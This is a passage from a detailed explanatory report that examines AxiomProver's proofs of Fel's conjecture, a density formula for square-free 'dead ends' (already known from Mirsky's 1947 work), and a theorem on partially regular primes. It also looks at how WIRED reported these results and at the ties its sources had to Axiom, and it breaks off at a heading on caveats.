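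Others were paying some attention to the polynomials. *A New Class of Relations for Homogeneous Symmetric Polynomials* (October 2025) cites both Fel's earlier study of them and the paper with Ono, but not the paper that contains the conjecture.

### What AxiomProver did and what people did

Chen and colleagues list AxiomProver's three input files, the two Lean files it wrote, and a script for checking the numerical examples, which was written by a person and not used by AxiomProver. The Lean files now run on a newer version of Lean than the one AxiomProver used in February, so the system's exact output is in the original versions of those files.

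Of the claims in the WIRED report, the one about an AI devising and verifying a proof by itself fits this case best. Axiom Math said there was "zero human involvement" after kickoff. By then, people had chosen the problem and written out the definitions.

Mathlib was enough for this problem, as Axiom's mathematicians had expected. One can define K_p from the polynomial Q(z) in the numerator alone, so Mathlib did not need a full theory of numerical semigroups or of syzygies. None of the four Mathlib files on Wang's and Topaz's list deals with syzygies, so a reader has to supply the step from the exponents of Q(z) to the relations between generators, which is undisputed textbook commutative algebra.

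Fel defined the polynomials T_n through alternating sums over pairs, triples and larger groups of variables. Axiom Math introduces them through a generating function, which is much closer to the form the proof needs. Both definitions are correct, but a prover given the second has less work to do. This is normal in mathematics, where a good formulation is often a large part of a solution, but it means that "zero human involvement" applies to the prover's run rather than the whole project.

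### How hard the problem was

On the Lean forum, Thomas Browning called the announcement "slightly overhyped". He had looked up Fel's 2020 paper and found six citations, five in papers Fel had written alone and one from Axiom. The count seems to have missed the paper by Amdeberhan and colleagues, but Fel co-wrote that one too, so it doesn't add a citation independent of him.

Timothy Chow was more cautious in the same discussion. He argued that no one can tell how hard a problem is until many people have tried it, and that a short solution doesn't prove a problem was easy. But it was not clear to him that anyone except Fel had worked on this one, so there was too little evidence to judge how hard it was.

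At least two other mathematicians, Tewodros Amdeberhan and Ono, knew about the conjecture. They had restated it in July 2025, in a paper whose main theorem amounts to the generating function for T_n. The only remaining step was to put z = eᵗ into the identity for the gaps. They may never have tried, since their paper was about something else, but the step was short and three people who were well placed to take it had not done so. This suggests that the problem had been overlooked more than it had resisted attack, so nothing supports the title of Harvey (2026), *Axiom.AI Just Solved a Math Problem No Human Could Crack*.

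Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, defended the result. He wrote that, whatever one thinks of the problem's difficulty, a machine had solved it without human involvement, and people had not known the answer before. He added that anyone who judged the conjecture easy from the length of the proof should try to prove it without looking at the proof.

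Buzzard did join the objections to the phrase "theory-building." Axiom's announcement on X had used it to contrast the result with the self-contained puzzles that AI systems had solved until then. Chow thought there was no sharp line between theory-building and puzzle-solving, and that a conjecture's subject area does not determine which of the two its solution is. Buzzard said that AxiomProver had solved a problem so that Fel could build a theory.

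Topaz was the harshest critic of the phrase, calling the contents of the Lean file "very very very far" from theory building. He then discovered that someone had posted the wrong link, and that he had been testing a file from another of Axiom's four papers. After examining the right file, he noted that it was less elementary and called it "pretty impressive" for an AI. He did not return to the question of theory building, but Chow's and Buzzard's objections hold for either file.

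### Reactions from outside Axiom

The warmest praise came from Scott Kominers, a professor at Harvard Business School, who told WIRED that he admired the proof's automation and instant verification as well as the elegance of the mathematics. According to the report, Kominers was familiar with Axiom's technology. That helps in judging the automation, but it also means the praise did not come from an outsider, and Kominers had other ties to the work. It is also hard to say who deserves credit for the elegance. The formula is Fel's, and people wrote the readable version of the proof by reconstructing it from AxiomProver's code. The idea of replacing z with eᵗ is neat, and AxiomProver deserves the credit for applying it here.

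Neither Fel nor any other specialist in numerical semigroups appears to have commented publicly on the proof. Fel's opinion would be the most interesting, since he knew better than anyone how much effort had gone into the problem, but as Ono's co-author he would not be an impartial judge.

Chen and colleagues published the paper in 2026 in the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A*, which had also published the paper by Amdeberhan, Fel and Ono. The February preprint had 21 authors, but the published version has five: Evan Chen, Kenny Lau, S. Lee, Ono and Jujian Zhang.

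There is little sign yet that other mathematicians are building on the theorem. The closest paper in subject is Grinfeld (2026), *Power sums of the roots of gap polynomials irreducible numerical semigroups*, dated 30 November. Grinfeld studies polynomials whose exponents are all gaps, of which Φ(z) is the simplest example, and shows that for certain symmetric semigroups the gth powers of a polynomial's roots add up to zero for every gap g. Grinfeld notes strong current interest in how numerical semigroups relate to symmetric polynomials, citing two works by Fel, but does not cite AxiomProver's proof.

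## Dead ends among square-free numbers: a result already known in 1947

Unlike Fel's conjecture, the problem about dead ends did not include a formula to prove. AxiomProver found a formula and proved it, and Lean verified the proof, but number theorists had known the theorem behind it for almost eighty years.

### Numbers that lead nowhere

A whole number is square-free if no perfect square larger than 1 divides it. For example, 21 = 3 · 7 and 22 = 2 · 11 are square-free, but 12 is not, because it is a multiple of 4. The proportion of whole numbers that are square-free is 6/π², or about 61%.

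A square-free walk starts at a square-free number and appends one digit at a time on the right, keeping every number square-free. Starting at 2 and always appending the smallest digit that works gives 2, 21, 210, 2101, 21010 and so on. A square-free number is a dead end if no digit can be appended to make another square-free number.

Base 2 has the simplest examples, because there are only two digits to try. Appending 0 doubles a number, and appending 1 doubles it and adds 1. The smallest dead end is 22, which can become only 44, which is divisible by 4, or 45, which is divisible by 9. The only others up to 100 are 58, 62 and 94.

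In base 10 all ten digits have to fail, which is much rarer. Miller and colleagues gave an 18-digit example, 231546210170694222, in *Walking to Infinity Along Some Number Theory sequences*. For each added digit, the table shows a square that divides the extended number.

| Digit appended | Square that divides the result |
|---|---|
| 0, 4 or 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 49 |
| 1 | 121 |
| 7 | 169 |
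| 9 | 289 |
| 2 | 361 |

These are the squares of the first eight primes. Deleting digits from the right of this number always leaves a square-free number, so a walk that starts at 2 can end here.

### The chance model

An infinite walk through the primes is unlikely, since a walk that starts at a one-digit prime contains at most eight primes. Square-free numbers do not thin out as they get larger, so an infinite walk through them is much more plausible. Following real walks on a computer requires factoring larger and larger numbers, so Miller and colleagues used a random model in which each extended number is square-free with probability 6/π², independently of the others.

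The probability that all ten digits fail is then (1 − 6/π²)¹⁰, or about 8.584 in 100,000. To handle longer walks, they used a recursion. A number has no walk longer than k + 1 steps if each of its ten extensions either fails or has no walk longer than k steps. Applying this repeatedly raises the probability of getting stuck only to 8.595 in 100,000. In the model, a starting number therefore has an infinite walk with probability about 99.991%, and nearly all the risk of getting stuck is at the first step. This makes the frequency of dead ends a natural way to compare the model with actual square-free numbers.

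The figure of 8.58 in 100,000 applies to a starting number that is already square-free, so Axiom's mathematicians multiplied it by 6/π² to predict a density of about 5.2 in 100,000 among all whole numbers. The true density is about 1.3 in a billion, roughly 40,000 times smaller.

The model fails because the ten extensions of N are consecutive numbers, from 10N to 10N + 9, and a given square can divide only a few of them. In the model, each digit fails with a probability of about 39%, and most of that comes from divisibility by 4 or 9. But 4 divides at most three of the ten extensions, and 9 divides at most one when N is square-free. At least six digits therefore have to fail because of larger squares, which seldom divide a given number. Each of those squares can divide only one extension, so a dead end in base 10 requires the squares of at least eight different primes.

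More than half of all square-free numbers can't be dead ends. If a square-free number N is odd and not divisible by 5, appending a 0 gives 10N = 2 · 5 · N, which is also square-free.

The 18-digit example shows the most common way for every digit to fail. N is even, which takes care of 0, 4 and 8. It ends in 2, which takes care of 5. The square 9 takes care of one more digit, and five larger prime squares divide the remaining five extensions. Multiplying the chances gives roughly

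1/4 · 1/5 · 5/9 · 4.5/10⁸ ≈ 1.2/10⁹,

which is most of the true density.

None of this refutes the 2024 paper. Miller and colleagues listed the independence assumption among their model's weaknesses, and they pointed out that appending 0 to an odd square-free number not divisible by 5 always gives another square-free number. They had also measured the dependence between successive numbers. For starting numbers up to a million, appending a random digit gives a square-free result about 63.1% of the time if the starting number is square-free, and 57.1% if it isn't. They did not calculate how often real dead ends occur.

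### Counting the dead ends exactly

Counting numbers whose extensions all fail to be square-free is awkward, because each extension can fail in infinitely many ways. The inclusion–exclusion principle lets mathematicians work instead with numbers whose extensions are all square-free, which are much easier to count.

In base 2, begin with the density of square-free N. Subtract the density of those for which 2N is also square-free, and of those for which 2N + 1 is. This subtracts the numbers for which both are square-free twice, so add their density back once:

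0.60793 − 0.40528 − 0.48395 + 0.32263 = 0.04133.

About 4.1% of whole numbers are dead ends in base 2, which agrees well with the four dead ends up to 100. The chance model predicts 9.3%. With only two digits, the mistake in the model makes its prediction a little over twice the actual figure.

Each of the four densities is a product over all primes. Take 0.48395, the density of N for which N and 2N + 1 are both square-free. For the prime 2, N must not be a multiple of 4, which leaves three of the four possible remainders. For an odd prime p, N must avoid two remainders on division by p², one that makes N a multiple of p² and one that makes 2N + 1 a multiple. So the density is

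3/4 · (1 − 2/9) · (1 − 2/25) · (1 − 2/49) · …

For finitely many primes, the Chinese remainder theorem allows this multiplication because conditions on remainders for different primes are independent. Only a small share of the numbers N up to X can have p² dividing N or one of its extensions for some prime p above a given cutoff, and that share shrinks as the cutoff rises. Letting the cutoff grow slowly with X therefore extends the product to all primes.

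Base 10 works the same way, with one term for every set S of digits, 1,024 in all:

density = Σ (−1)^|S| · ∏ (1 − ν_p(S)/p²).

Here |S| is the number of digits in S, and the product runs over all primes p. ν_p(S) is the number of remainders on division by p² that N must avoid so that p² divides neither N nor any 10N + d with d in S. The primes 2, 3 and 5 need separate treatment, because 2 and 5 divide 10, and because the digits 0 and 9 leave the same remainder on division by 9. For primes from 7 onwards, ν_p(S) is always 1 plus the number of non-zero digits in S, so it can take only ten values, and the infinite part of the calculation reduces to ten products. AxiomProver found and proved a formula of this kind for every base, not just base 10.

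### Infinite walks are still an open question

The formula gives the density of dead ends, which is much lower than the model predicted. This makes the conjecture that an infinite square-free walk exists more believable, but does not prove it.

A low density of dead ends can't by itself rule out that every square-free walk from a single digit eventually stops, because the numbers on these walks are also very sparse. Miller and colleagues found that the walks can reach 6 numbers with one digit, 39 with two, 251 with three and 2,568,499 with eight. Each extra digit multiplies the count by about 6.3, but the number of dead ends of a given length eventually grows tenfold with each digit, as the number of whole numbers does. If both trends continue, there are more dead ends than reachable numbers from about 45 digits on. It would be very strange if the dead ends were concentrated on the walks,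 but a proof would have to show that they are not.

### What Mirsky had proved

Steven J. Miller and Scott Kominers commented on a draft of Axiom's paper. Miller is the first author of the 2024 paper, and Kominers had written a paper about appending digits to Fibonacci numbers. After Axiom's mathematicians posted their paper, Kannan Soundararajan, a number theorist at Stanford, told them that Leon Mirsky had obtained the result in 1947.

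Mirsky's paper is a five-page note in the *Quarterly Journal of Mathematics*. Two years later, Mirsky's *On the Frequency of Pairs of Square-Free Numbers with a Given Difference* summarised its result. Given distinct whole numbers k₁, k₂, …, kₛ, the theorem estimates how many n up to x make n + k₁, n + k₂, …, n + kₛ all square-free. The count is Ax plus a much smaller error, where the constant A can be written as a product over primes. The theorem also holds with cubes, or any chosen higher power, in place of squares.

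For two consecutive numbers, n and n + 1, the constant is the product of 1 − 2/p² over all primes, about 0.32263. The last term in the calculation for base 2 has the same value because it counts the N for which the consecutive numbers 2N and 2N + 1 are both square-free.

This kind of theorem was known before 1947. S. S. Pillai published the square-free case in 1936, and Mirsky credited him in *Generalizations of a Problem of Pillai*, which extended the result to higher powers and reduced the error.

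Mirsky's theorem, as he summarised it, is about n plus various constants, while a dead end involves N and 10N + d, so it is not quite the theorem that dead ends require. The difference is small, because writing n = 10N turns the extensions into n + d, with n restricted to multiples of 10, and this restriction changes only the factors for the primes 2 and 5. Mirsky remarked in 1949 that his newer method for pairs also worked for numbers of the form q₁n + k₁ and q₂n + k₂. *Pairs of k-free Numbers, consecutive square-full Numbers* (2012) contains a theorem for any number of such expressions, provided no two are proportional. N and 10N are proportional, but one can leave N out because it is square-free whenever 10N is.

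A specialist could derive the density of dead ends from any of these theorems in a few lines of inclusion–exclusion, and mathematicians would normally call such a result a corollary. Axiom's authors were therefore right to credit Mirsky, even if the question about appended digits and the value of 1.3 in a billion came later.

The older theorems also have stronger error terms. All of them give a count up to x as a constant times x plus an error, and the table lists the size of the error. Here ε is an arbitrarily small positive number.

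| Result | Numbers that must all be square-free | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Pillai, 1936 | n + k₁, …, n + kₛ | x / log x |
| Mirsky, 1947 | n + k₁, …, n + kₛ | x^(2/3 + ε) |
| *Pairs of k-free Numbers*, 2012 | a₁n + b₁, …, aᵣn + bᵣ | x^(3/5 + ε) |
| Axiom's paper, 2026 | N and chosen extensions of N | x / √(log x) |

Axiom's error bound is weaker than Pillai's from ninety years earlier. The difference matters more than usual because the main term is only 1.3 billionths of x. If one ignores the unknown constants in the error terms, Mirsky's bound drops below the main term once x has about 27 digits, while Axiom's does so only when x has more than 10¹⁷ digits. Axiom's bound is still enough to prove that the density exists and has the stated value, which was all Axiom had asked for.

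### The correction

Chen and colleagues added a notice to the page that holds the Lean files, where they say they learned from Soundararajan that the result was "previously obtained by Mirsky in 1947". An earlier copy of the page lists the same input and output files but does not have the notice.

They gave a fuller explanation in a comment attached to the preprint. According to wal.sh's *AxiomProver* (2026), a set of technical notes on a personal website, they wrote that they had relied on the 2024 paper by Miller and colleagues, which did not mention Mirsky, and had mistaken it for the state of the art. They also said they would not submit their own paper to a journal.

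The explanation only partly excuses the mistake. The 2024 paper is mostly about random models and walks among primes, and it did not claim to survey research on square-free numbers. People who work on square-free numbers had not forgotten Mirsky. *Squarefrees are Gaussian in short intervals* (2021), for example, cites a related paper of his about patterns among numbers not divisible by rth powers. But a search for "digit walks" or "dead ends" would probably have led back to Miller and colleagues. Finding Mirsky's work required recognising the problem as a question about several square-free numbers at once, as Soundararajan did.

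Axiom handled the correction well. Its mathematicians named the person who had told them of the earlier result, acknowledged that Mirsky had been first, and gave up the prospect of a publication. They did not try to save the claim by arguing, as they could have, that Mirsky had never considered digits.

The count of four unsolved problems was harder to correct. WIRED's report came out within days of the preprints, and Soundararajan wrote only after the paper was public, so the report almost certainly appeared before anyone at Axiom knew of the earlier result. It is unclear whether WIRED later amended the count.

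In the notes by wal.sh, the entry on dead ends tells the story of Mirsky and states that the problem was not previously unsolved. The overview at the top of the same page still credits AxiomProver with solving "four previously unsolved mathematical problems", so a reader who stops there gets the wrong number.

### What AxiomProver achieved

The discovery of Mirsky's theorem did not affect the proof, since Lean had checked the formula's correctness but not its novelty. Mirsky's work is further evidence that the formula is right, because it leads to the same density independently of AxiomProver.

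Axiom's preference for problems within reach of Mathlib may have made a rediscovery more likely, because if standard tools can solve a problem, somebody may have done so long ago, perhaps in different words. Some apparently new AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős were also already in print.

This was in one way a harder test than Fel's conjecture, because AxiomProver had to find the formula. Chen and colleagues note that problem.lean contains "the answer itself (computed by AxiomProver)". The system had to come up with an alternating sum of products and, for every base b, handle the awkward primes, which are those that divide b or whose squares are at most b.

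A question of this type also leaves more for people to check. Someone who asks for a formula can get back a true but useless statement, such as one that defines a constant as the density of dead ends and then proves that the density equals that constant. Lean would accept that proof, so a person has to read the statement and decide whether it answers the question. In this case it plainly does, because anyone can compute the products and get 1.3 in a billion.

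AxiomProver may have met the argument in its training data, which would make the proof somewhat less impressive. The method is standard in analytic number theory, and theorems like Mirsky's have been in print for decades. Even so, the system had to recognise that the argument applied to appended digits, adapt it to every base and write out each step in Lean, all without help.

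## Partially regular primes and the link to Fermat's Last Theorem

The fourth theorem is about Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appear in formulas for sums such as 1⁵ + 2⁵ + … + n⁵. In the nineteenth century Ernst Kummer used Bernoulli numbers to prove many cases of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is why WIRED's report mentions Fermat.

### Kummer's regular primes

Suppose that xᵖ + yᵖ = zᵖ for some odd prime p. The left-hand side splits into p factors of the form x + ζᵃy, where ζ is a complex number whose pth power is 1, so the product of these factors is a pth power. If numbers of this kind had unique prime factorizations, as whole numbers do, each factor would more or less be a pth power itself, which would lead to a contradiction. Gabriel Lamé presented such a proof in Paris in 1847. According to Broadhurst's *Irregular Primes* (2001), Joseph Liouville objected that Lamé had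 wrongly assumed unique factorization. Unique factorization fails for p = 23, for example.

Kummer found that the argument still works if p does not divide the size of the class group, a finite group that measures how badly unique factorization fails. A prime with this property is called regular. For p = 23 the size is 3, so 23 is regular and Fermat's Last Theorem holds for exponent 23. For p = 37 the size is 37, so 37 is irregular, and it is the smallest such prime.

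Class groups are hard to compute, but Bernoulli numbers provide an easier test. They are the numbers B_n in

t/(eᵗ − 1) = B_0 + B_1·t + B_2·t²/2! + B_3·t³/3! + …

The Bernoulli numbers with an odd index are zero from B_3 onwards. Those with an even index, starting from B_2, begin B_2 = 1/6, B_4 = −1/30, B_6 = 1/42, B_8 = −1/30, B_10 = 5/66 and B_12 = −691/2730. Kummer showed in 1850 that a prime p is regular exactly when it divides none of the numerators of B_2, B_4, …, B_{p−3}, as Luca, Pizarro-Madariaga and Pomerance recount in *On the counting function of irregular primes*.

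About 60% of primes seem to be regular. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Irregular prime number* gives 60.75% for the odd primes below 125,000, very close to the 60.65% (1/√e) that Carl Ludwig Siegel conjectured in 1964. K. L. Jensen proved in 1915 that there are infinitely many irregular primes, but whether there are infinitely many regular primes is still an open question, according to OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

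### A shorter list of numerators

Axiom's theorem replaces Kummer's test with a weaker one. Choose a number α greater than ½, and let

M(p) = ⌊√p / (log p)^α⌋,

where log is the natural logarithm. Call p partially regular if it divides none of the numerators of B_2, B_4, and so on up to index M(p). The theorem states that at most C·X/(log X)^(2α) of the primes up to X fail this test, for some constant C that may depend on α. Since there are about X/log X primes up to X, the proportion that fail tends to zero. This is the sense in which "almost all" primes are partially regular, although infinitely many may still fail.

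The new test is much easier to pass. For a prime near a million, Kummer's list has almost 500,000 numerators, while the shorter list has at most about 134. The table gives some irregular primes, with α just above ½.

| Prime | A numerator it divides | Where the shorter list stops | Partially regular? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | B_32 | about 3 | Yes |
| 691 | B_12 | about 10 | Yes |
| 3,617 | B_16 | about 21 | No |
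| 43,867 | B_18 | about 64 | No |

The prime 691 is irregular because it divides the numerator of B_12, but for this prime the weaker test checks Bernoulli numbers only up to an index of about 10, so it does not check B_12.

A rough probability argument suggests that the theorem is true. Suppose p divides each numerator with probability 1/p, independently of the others. Then the probability that p divides none of the roughly p/2 numerators on Kummer's list, and so is regular, is about 1/√e, which is Siegel's figure. The shorter list has fewer than √p/2 numerators, so p would divide at least one of them with probability less than 1/(2√p), which tends to zero as p grows. By the same reasoning, for any list whose length grows more slowly than p, almost all primes should divide none of the numerators. The square-root limit comes from the method of proof and is probably not the true limit.

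### Counting the primes that fail

The proof does not test any primes. It bounds how many of them could possibly fail.

Apart from a few very small primes, M(p) increases with p, so for primes up to X the list never goes past m = M(X). A prime that fails must divide one of the numerators up to that index, and so divides their product. The number of failures is therefore at most the number of distinct primes dividing the product.

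For X = 4,000 and α just above ½, the list stops before 22. The ten numerators up to B_20, ignoring signs, are 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 691, 7, 3,617, 43,867 and 174,611. Only seven primes divide any of these numerators, because 174,611 = 283 · 617 and the others larger than 1 are prime. One of the seven, 43,867, is above 4,000, so at most six of the 550 primes up to 4,000 can fail, and only 3,617 does.

For general X, the argument has four steps:

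1. Euler's formula |B_2k| = 2·(2k)!·ζ(2k)/(2π)²ᵏ gives the size of a Bernoulli number. Here ζ(2k) is the sum 1 + 1/2²ᵏ + 1/3²ᵏ + …, which lies between 1 and 2, so most of the growth comes from the factorial. The numerator is this number times the denominator, which the von Staudt–Clausen theorem controls. The logarithm of each numerator is then at most a constant times m log m.
2. There are about m/2 numerators, so the logarithm of their product is at most a constant times m² log m.
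3. If r different primes divide a number N, then N is at least 1 · 2 · 3 · … · r. This makes r at most a constant times log N / log log N. For the product in step 2, log log N is at least about log m, which cancels the extra log m and leaves a constant times m².
4. Since m² is at most X/(log X)^(2α), this is the bound in the theorem.

Because of the cancellation in step 3, α only has to be greater than ½. If the proof used the cruder bound that every prime factor is at least 2, the factor log m would remain, and α would have to be greater than 1.

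In an experiment separate from the main run, and with extra resources, AxiomProver found that C = 10 works for every α greater than ½. Chen and colleagues put the Lean files for this stronger version in the same public repository as the main proof. With this constant and α = 1, the bound puts the proportion of failures below 1% only when X has more than 434 digits. With α = 0.51, it gives no information until X has more than 10⁴⁹ digits. Failures are probably much rarer than the bound allows, since the probability argument predicts only about √X/(log X)^(1+α) of them up to X.

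Axiom Math lists the Prime Number Theorem, which gives the estimate X/log X for the number of primes up to X, among the tools AxiomProver had to use. This seems to be a mistake. In the notes to their Lean files, Chen and colleagues say they supplied a formalization of the theorem in some experiments, but it "ended up not being needed". The steps above do not need it either. It is useful afterwards for comparing the number of failures with the number of all primes, but Chebyshev's weaker estimates from the 1850s are enough for that.

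### What the theorem has to do with Fermat

The proof that Lean checked uses Euler's formula, estimates for factorials and a bound on the number of prime factors, none of which came from work on Fermat's equation. WIRED's report that the proof draws on tools developed for Fermat's Last Theorem is therefore hardly true of that proof. The theorem does use a weaker form of a test from Kummer's work on the equation, but the method of proof does not come from that work.

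The description better fits the consequences that Axiom's mathematicians draw from the theorem. The part of the class group that matters for Kummer's argument splits into p − 1 pieces, half of them "odd" and half "even". Jacques Herbrand proved in 1932 that if p does not divide the numerator of B_2k, a particular odd piece is trivial. Heinrich-Wolfgang Leopoldt's reflection principle of 1958 then implies that a corresponding even piece is trivial too. The theorem therefore implies that, for almost all primes, the even pieces numbered 2, 4, and so on up to M(p) are trivial. This is a small part of Vandiver's conjecture, which states that all the even pieces are trivial for every prime.

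Ken Ribet proved the converse of Herbrand's theorem in 1976, and Barry Mazur and Andrew Wiles determined the sizes of the odd pieces in 1984. Herbrand's theorem is enough to show that a piece is trivial. Ribet's converse shows that the piece is nontrivial whenever p divides the numerator, so the test is exact. Axiom's mathematicians cite these theorems and did not ask AxiomProver to prove them.

The names Ribet and Wiles may confuse readers, because both men are far better known for their part in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem itself. That proof, which Wiles completed with Richard Taylor in the 1990s, uses elliptic curves and has no role in the new theorem. Axiom Math recounts its history at some length before turning to Kummer, so a reader could easily connect the two. Formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was a separate and much larger job, which Anthropic described later in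 2026 in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

Partial regularity does not help with Fermat's equation. Kummer's argument requires that p divide none of the numerators on his list, so it fails for 691 even though 691 passes the shorter test. An older result by Martin Eichler proves part of Fermat's theorem under a weaker condition than regularity. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics, it covers the "first case", in which p divides none of x, y and z, for primes that divide fewer than √p − 2 of the numerators on Kummer's list. Partial regularity does not guarantee this condition, because it covers only the beginning of the list.

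The theorem does have consequences for congruences between modular forms, and the classic example of such a congruence involves the prime 691. Ramanujan's function τ(n) is the coefficient of qⁿ in q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴…, and it always leaves the same remainder on division by 691 as the sum of the eleventh powers of the divisors of n. For n = 2, τ(n) is −24 and the sum is 1 + 2¹¹ = 2,049, so they differ by 2,073 = 3 · 691. The congruence holds because 691 divides the numerator of the Bernoulli number B_12. For almost all primes p, partial regularity rules out congruences of this type when the index of the Bernoulli number is at most M(p).

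### Whether anyone had posed the problem

Axiom Math called the theorem "an open problem rooted in the deepest soil of number theory", but in the paper, its mathematicians cite nobody who had posed the problem. They refer to "the conjecture" in the abstract, yet they present the work as a case study in which they asked AxiomProver to prove a given statement, Theorem 1.1. They describe the methods as standard for experts in analytic number theory and say that, to the best of their knowledge, the result is new.

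This theorem was formulated as a test, so it was not an open problem in the same sense as the Chen–Gendron conjecture or Fel's conjecture. Those had been in print for about five years, and mathematicians other than AxiomProver's developers wanted to know the answer. Proving a theorem formulated as a test is little evidence about whether AI can solve problems on which people have been stuck.

The closest earlier work appears to be the paper by Luca and colleagues, which Axiom's preprint does not cite. They also multiplied together the numerators of Bernoulli numbers (after dividing each B_2n by 2n, which makes no difference to this test) and counted the distinct primes dividing the product. But they needed a lower bound on this count to show that there are many irregular primes, whereas Axiom's theorem needs an upper bound.

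The lower bound is much harder. Using deep results about logarithms of rational numbers, Luca and colleagues proved that the number of irregular primes up to x is at least about log log x / log log log x. Ignoring the error term, this gives only about three irregular primes up to 10¹⁰⁰. In the proof, they showed that each of the first N numerators is less than N²ᴺ when N is large. The upper bound follows almost at once, because the product of these numerators is then less than N to the power 2N², and step 3 above limits the number of its prime factors to a constant times N². Luca and colleagues had no reason to take this step and did not state anything like partial regularity, but a specialist who wanted Axiom's theorem could have derived it from their paper in a paragraph.

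The theorem is probably new. No earlier statement of it has come to light, and Chen and colleagues have not added a notice of earlier work to its code page, though they added one for dead ends after learning of Mirsky's 1947 result. That case is a reason for caution, because an older version could exist under a different description.

### What number theorists have made of it

Axiom's mathematicians thank Ribet, Ashvin Swaminathan and Ila Varma for comments on the paper. Ribet is especially well placed to comment because he proved half of the Herbrand–Ribet theorem. Swaminathan, a number theorist, lists AI-assisted theorem-proving and formal verification among his interests in *Research*. Their comments may well have improved the paper, but the acknowledgement does not show what they said or whether they consider the result new or important. Ngo quotes Ribet calling Ono "a larger-than-life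 figure in mathematics", but Ribet was talking about Ono's standing, and he said it before the theorem appeared.

Number theorists do not seem to have assessed the theorem in public. The forum discussion that Nguyễn started was about Fel's conjecture, and nobody in it commented on the theorem about primes.

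## The WIRED report and the people it quoted

Most readers learned of the four proofs from Will Knight's WIRED article of 4 February, or from someone who had read it. Knight described the individual results and made broader claims about what AxiomProver can do and what it might be good for. He supported these broader claims with remarks from four people, all with some connection to Axiom or to the papers.

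### The headline and the space given to each result

WIRED stated as fact in its headline that a new AI math startup had just cracked four previously unsolved problems. The subheading was more careful: "Axiom says its AI found solutions to several long-standing math problems". When Soundararajan pointed out Mirsky's theorem, he showed that the headline was wrong about one of the four. The subheading was still true, because Axiom had said this, but readers couldn't tell from it whether anyone else had checked the claim.

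The headline had room for the attribution, which took the news aggregator Techmeme only two words, "it claims", in *A look at Axiom, which is building AxiomProver*.

"Long-standing" was also generous. The two published conjectures were about five years old, and Axiom's own mathematicians had formulated the other two problems.

Knight spent the most time on the Chen–Gendron conjecture, which makes the best story because it has a mathematician who was stuck, a chance meeting and a proof the next morning. Fel's conjecture got less space, as the example of a proof the system produced entirely by itself. Knight included the results about dead ends and primes in the count but gave them no more than a sentence each, without mentioning who had posed the problems. None of the people quoted discussed them, so readers learned least about the two results whose problems had the weakest claim to being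 unsolved.

### Four people and their connections

| Person | Position | Connection to Axiom or the papers | What WIRED told readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawei Chen | Mathematician at Boston College | Posed the conjecture with Gendron; wrote the paper on its proof with four Axiom mathematicians | The conjecture was his, and he worked with Axiom on the paper |
| Ken Ono | Founding mathematician at Axiom | Author of all four papers; owns shares in the company | He had joined Axiom, the startup of a former student |
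| Carina Hong | Founder and chief executive of Axiom | Author of three of the papers, under the name Letong Hong; a principal investigator of the engineering team in the fourth | She runs Axiom |
| Scott Kominers | Professor at Harvard Business School | Commented on a draft of the dead-ends paper, which also cites his work; Ono mentored him | He was familiar with Axiom's technology |

Knight was open about the first three. *Legendary US mathematician Ken Ono* (Linh, 2026) had already reported in January that Ono was joining a former student's startup. An attentive reader of the WIRED article would have understood that Ono and Hong were speaking for their own company and that Chen was talking about his own problem.

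Kominers is the difficult case, because his Harvard title makes him look like the independent expert. He is well qualified to follow the mathematics, with a degree in the subject as well as a doctorate in business economics, and his homepage does not list Axiom among his advisory clients. But Chen and colleagues thank him in the paper on dead ends, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years*, reported that Ono had mentored both Kominers and Hong. The description "familiar with Axiom's technology" omits both connections.

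His connection to the company later became closer. In June, Lichtenberg reported in Fortune that Kominers was leading a project called EconLib together with Axiom's team. It aims to build a public library of economic theory in Lean, like Mathlib for mathematics. The project's first result concerned Robert Aumann's theorem that, roughly, two rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. In *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credited Kominers and a group from Axiom with formalizing the proof. *Lean Pool* (2026), a paper about an archive of formalized mathematics, cites an article that Kominers, Ono, two of Ono's co-authors on the dead-ends paper, and Ruize Chen wrote about the theorem.

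It would be unfair to judge the February article by all of this, because Lichtenberg does not say when the collaboration began, and Knight could not have disclosed it if it had not yet started. But the acknowledgement and the mentoring are older, and Knight could have disclosed them in half a sentence.

### What the connections do and do not imply

Who the four people were does not make anything they told WIRED false. Chen was describing his own experience, which he knew better than anyone. Ono said that the humans had missed something, and he was right in the sense that no one had published the link to Jacobi symbols. Kominers said that AxiomProver had solved Fel's problem automatically and that the proof had been verified, and anyone with a copy of Lean can confirm the verification.

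Because Lean had checked so much, Knight needed outsiders less to confirm that the results were correct than to judge whether they were new and whether they mattered. People close to the work can be honest about these questions and still judge them poorly, because they know how much effort went into a result, hope it is important, and have usually read the same earlier papers as those who produced it.

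It is less clear that an independent source would have prevented the mistake about dead ends. Kominers and Steven J. Miller had both commented on a draft, and the mistake remained. Knight would have needed to ask someone who knew the literature on square-free numbers about a result he planned to mention only in passing. An outside number theorist could more easily have told him that two of the four problems were Axiom's own, which was in the papers and would have changed the headline.

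Two later articles handled the same difficulty in other ways. In Fortune, Lichtenberg also relied mainly on Hong, Ono and Kominers, but he added Brian Albrecht, an economist who uses Lean, and told readers that Albrecht had no affiliation with the company. Albrecht liked the idea of the library, but he was the one who described its limits. He said the big disputes in antitrust cases are about matters such as how to define a market, not about proving results in a model. He also said there was "no way around" having different people check new results.

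The other article is about OpenAI's solution of a problem posed by Paul Erdős in 1946. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* includes comments by the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood and discloses that she had also provided a commentary for OpenAI. She thought that the experts who gathered to study the AI's answer would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one. A source connected to a company can still be critical of its work, and disclosing the connection lets readers decide how much weight to give the source's praise or criticism.

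### The caveats

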